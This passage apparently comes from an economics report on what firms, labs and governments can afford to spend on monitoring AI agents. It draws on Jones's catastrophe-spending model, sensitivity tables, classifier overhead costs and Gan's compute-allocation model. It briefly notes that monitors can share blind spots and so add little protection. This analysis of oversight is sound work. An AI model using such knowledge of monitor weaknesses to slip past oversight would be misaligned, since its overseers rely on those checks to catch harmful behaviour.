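where *s* is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of the average person's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so it would be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP.

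Effectiveness itself depends on how much people have already spent, so Jones also solves a fuller version. Some of the risk is impossible to remove, and the rest falls exponentially with spending:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−*αx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *x* is spending, and *α* is how well spending works. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is a half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

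The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change from the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Society also values one future generation | 29.5% |

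Better technology for reducing the risk doesn't always justify more spending. At 80%, the best amount to spend is lower than in the main case because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, with fewer than 2% of runs in between. The model has a sharp threshold. With the main case's other values, a risk below about 0.24% justifies no spending, while a risk of 0.26% justifies spending 1% of GDP. If the risk is much above a quarter of a percent, and money can reduce it about as well as Jones assumes, the model supports spending several percent of GDP.

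That second condition is the weak point, because the effectiveness values are Jones's guesses and no experiment can test them. Monitoring in particular may run into limits that more spending can't overcome, since a second AI checker adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and also find that society should be willing to pay very large sums to avoid an AI catastrophe. They describe present spending on AI safety as close to zero percent of GDP. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30% a year and is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

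Jones's figures cover every way of reducing the risk, including safety research, so monitoring would account for only part of them. If the United States spent 1% of its GDP on monitoring alone, *m* would be about 24% on the broad measure of AI spending, and if it spent 8.1%, *m* would be nearly 200%. Both exceed the 18% that a shared mandate might sustain where AI is a major cost. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and described the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma.

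Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A tax could also fund monitoring, and firms that bought little monitoring would still have to contribute. But it might have side effects. In an example with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if one industry pays it and worse off if the other does, because each charge also changes investment in the industry that doesn't pay it.

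### What could change the estimate

Cheaper monitors would let firms buy more protection within the same limits. Anthropic's first misuse classifiers, with an overhead of 23.7%, would have been far above the 5% ceiling, while the latest ones, at about 1%, are well below it. Firms may not spend all of the savings on more monitoring. In the earlier example of a firm with a $1 million expected loss, when the cost of halving the risk fell from $400,000 to $100,000, the best level of spending fell by 12%, but the remaining loss fell by 75%. For a monitor that needs 20% of AI spending today, a fourfold fall in cost would do more to make it affordable than any plausible price premium.

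If AI gets cheaper faster than human review does, *m* rises, but this isn't necessarily a problem. A firm that spends $20 on AI and $2 on review for every $100 of value added has an overhead ratio of 10%. If the price of AI falls by 80% and the firm runs the same number of agents, it spends $4 on AI and still $2 on review. Its overhead ratio rises to 50%, but the cost gap is still 2%, and the review prevents the same losses as before.

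If the firm uses the lower price to run five times as many agents, human review costs five times as much and the cost gap rises to 10%. That is too high for any of the three arrangements unless the extra agents add a lot of value or the extra checks prevent a lot of losses. Firms seem to use more AI when prices fall. After a 21% fall in the price of tokens, a firm that keeps its AI budget constant buys 27% more of them, and total spending has risen. The 5% ceiling will therefore cover less and less human review, and firms will have to rely on automated checks and samples.

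Monitoring could be easier to sustain among AI customers if the market has only a few large developers. If every major developer included the same monitoring in its price, no customer could undercut another by skipping it. According to 方, 44.8% of American businesses paid for Anthropic's products in October, 40.6% for OpenAI's and 6.3% for xAI's. But customers aren't tied to one developer. Ramp found that the heaviest users buy from several and that firms increasingly choose cheaper models, including ones from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A developer that charged much more for monitoring would lose some customers.

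AI is nearly the whole business for its developers. If their AI spending equals their value added, the formula for a national mandate gives a ceiling of only 7%. OpenAI already reports using about 20% as much compute for monitoring as for the inference it monitors, so a leading developer can evidently exceed the ceiling for a while. OpenAI has a chance of winning the AI race to protect, and it had just been through the Hugging Face attack.

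*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to work out how much compute such an overhead would take from a developer. In its reference case, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. An overhead of 18% would need about 15% of all the lab's compute. If all of that came from the customers' share, they would lose a third of their compute.

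The lab could take the compute from capability research instead. In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so cutting research's share from 50% to 35% slows it by about 16%. Because the lab's total compute keeps growing, the 18 months of research in the reference case would take about two months longer. If each month of delay loses 2.75% of the expected payoff, as estimated earlier, a lab that did this alone among three would lose almost 6%. If all three did it, each would lose only about 0.5%. A few developers could therefore sustain an 18% overhead much more easily if they all adopted it.

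Gan asks whether taking computing power from customers or from capability research would harm customers less, once the effects on future services are included. It should come from customers if they can use most of the computing power that becomes free when the research is finished. Otherwise, some should come from capability research as well. One leading lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that at such a lab, taking computing power from capability research harms customers less in either case. This result concerns safety research, but monitoring involves the same choice between the two sources.

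A severe incident would raise all the ceilings, at least for a time. If a firm raised its estimate of what unmonitored agents could cost it from 10% of AI spending to 30%, the most it should spend on monitoring under Gordon and Loeb's rule would rise from 3.7% to 11%. Governments could go further than firms. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Spending the same share of GDP on AI monitoring would nearly double what the country spends on AI.

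The pandemic is an imperfect guide, as Jones acknowledges, because it was fairly short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Most of that cost came from people avoiding risky activities, not from paying for inspections. After a serious AI accident, many firms might simply stop using agents for dangerous work. That would lower *a* without raising *m*, and it could make people safer than more monitoring would. But the firms would have a reason to start again once people became less worried, and their monitoring would then stay above 5% only if a law passed before then required it.
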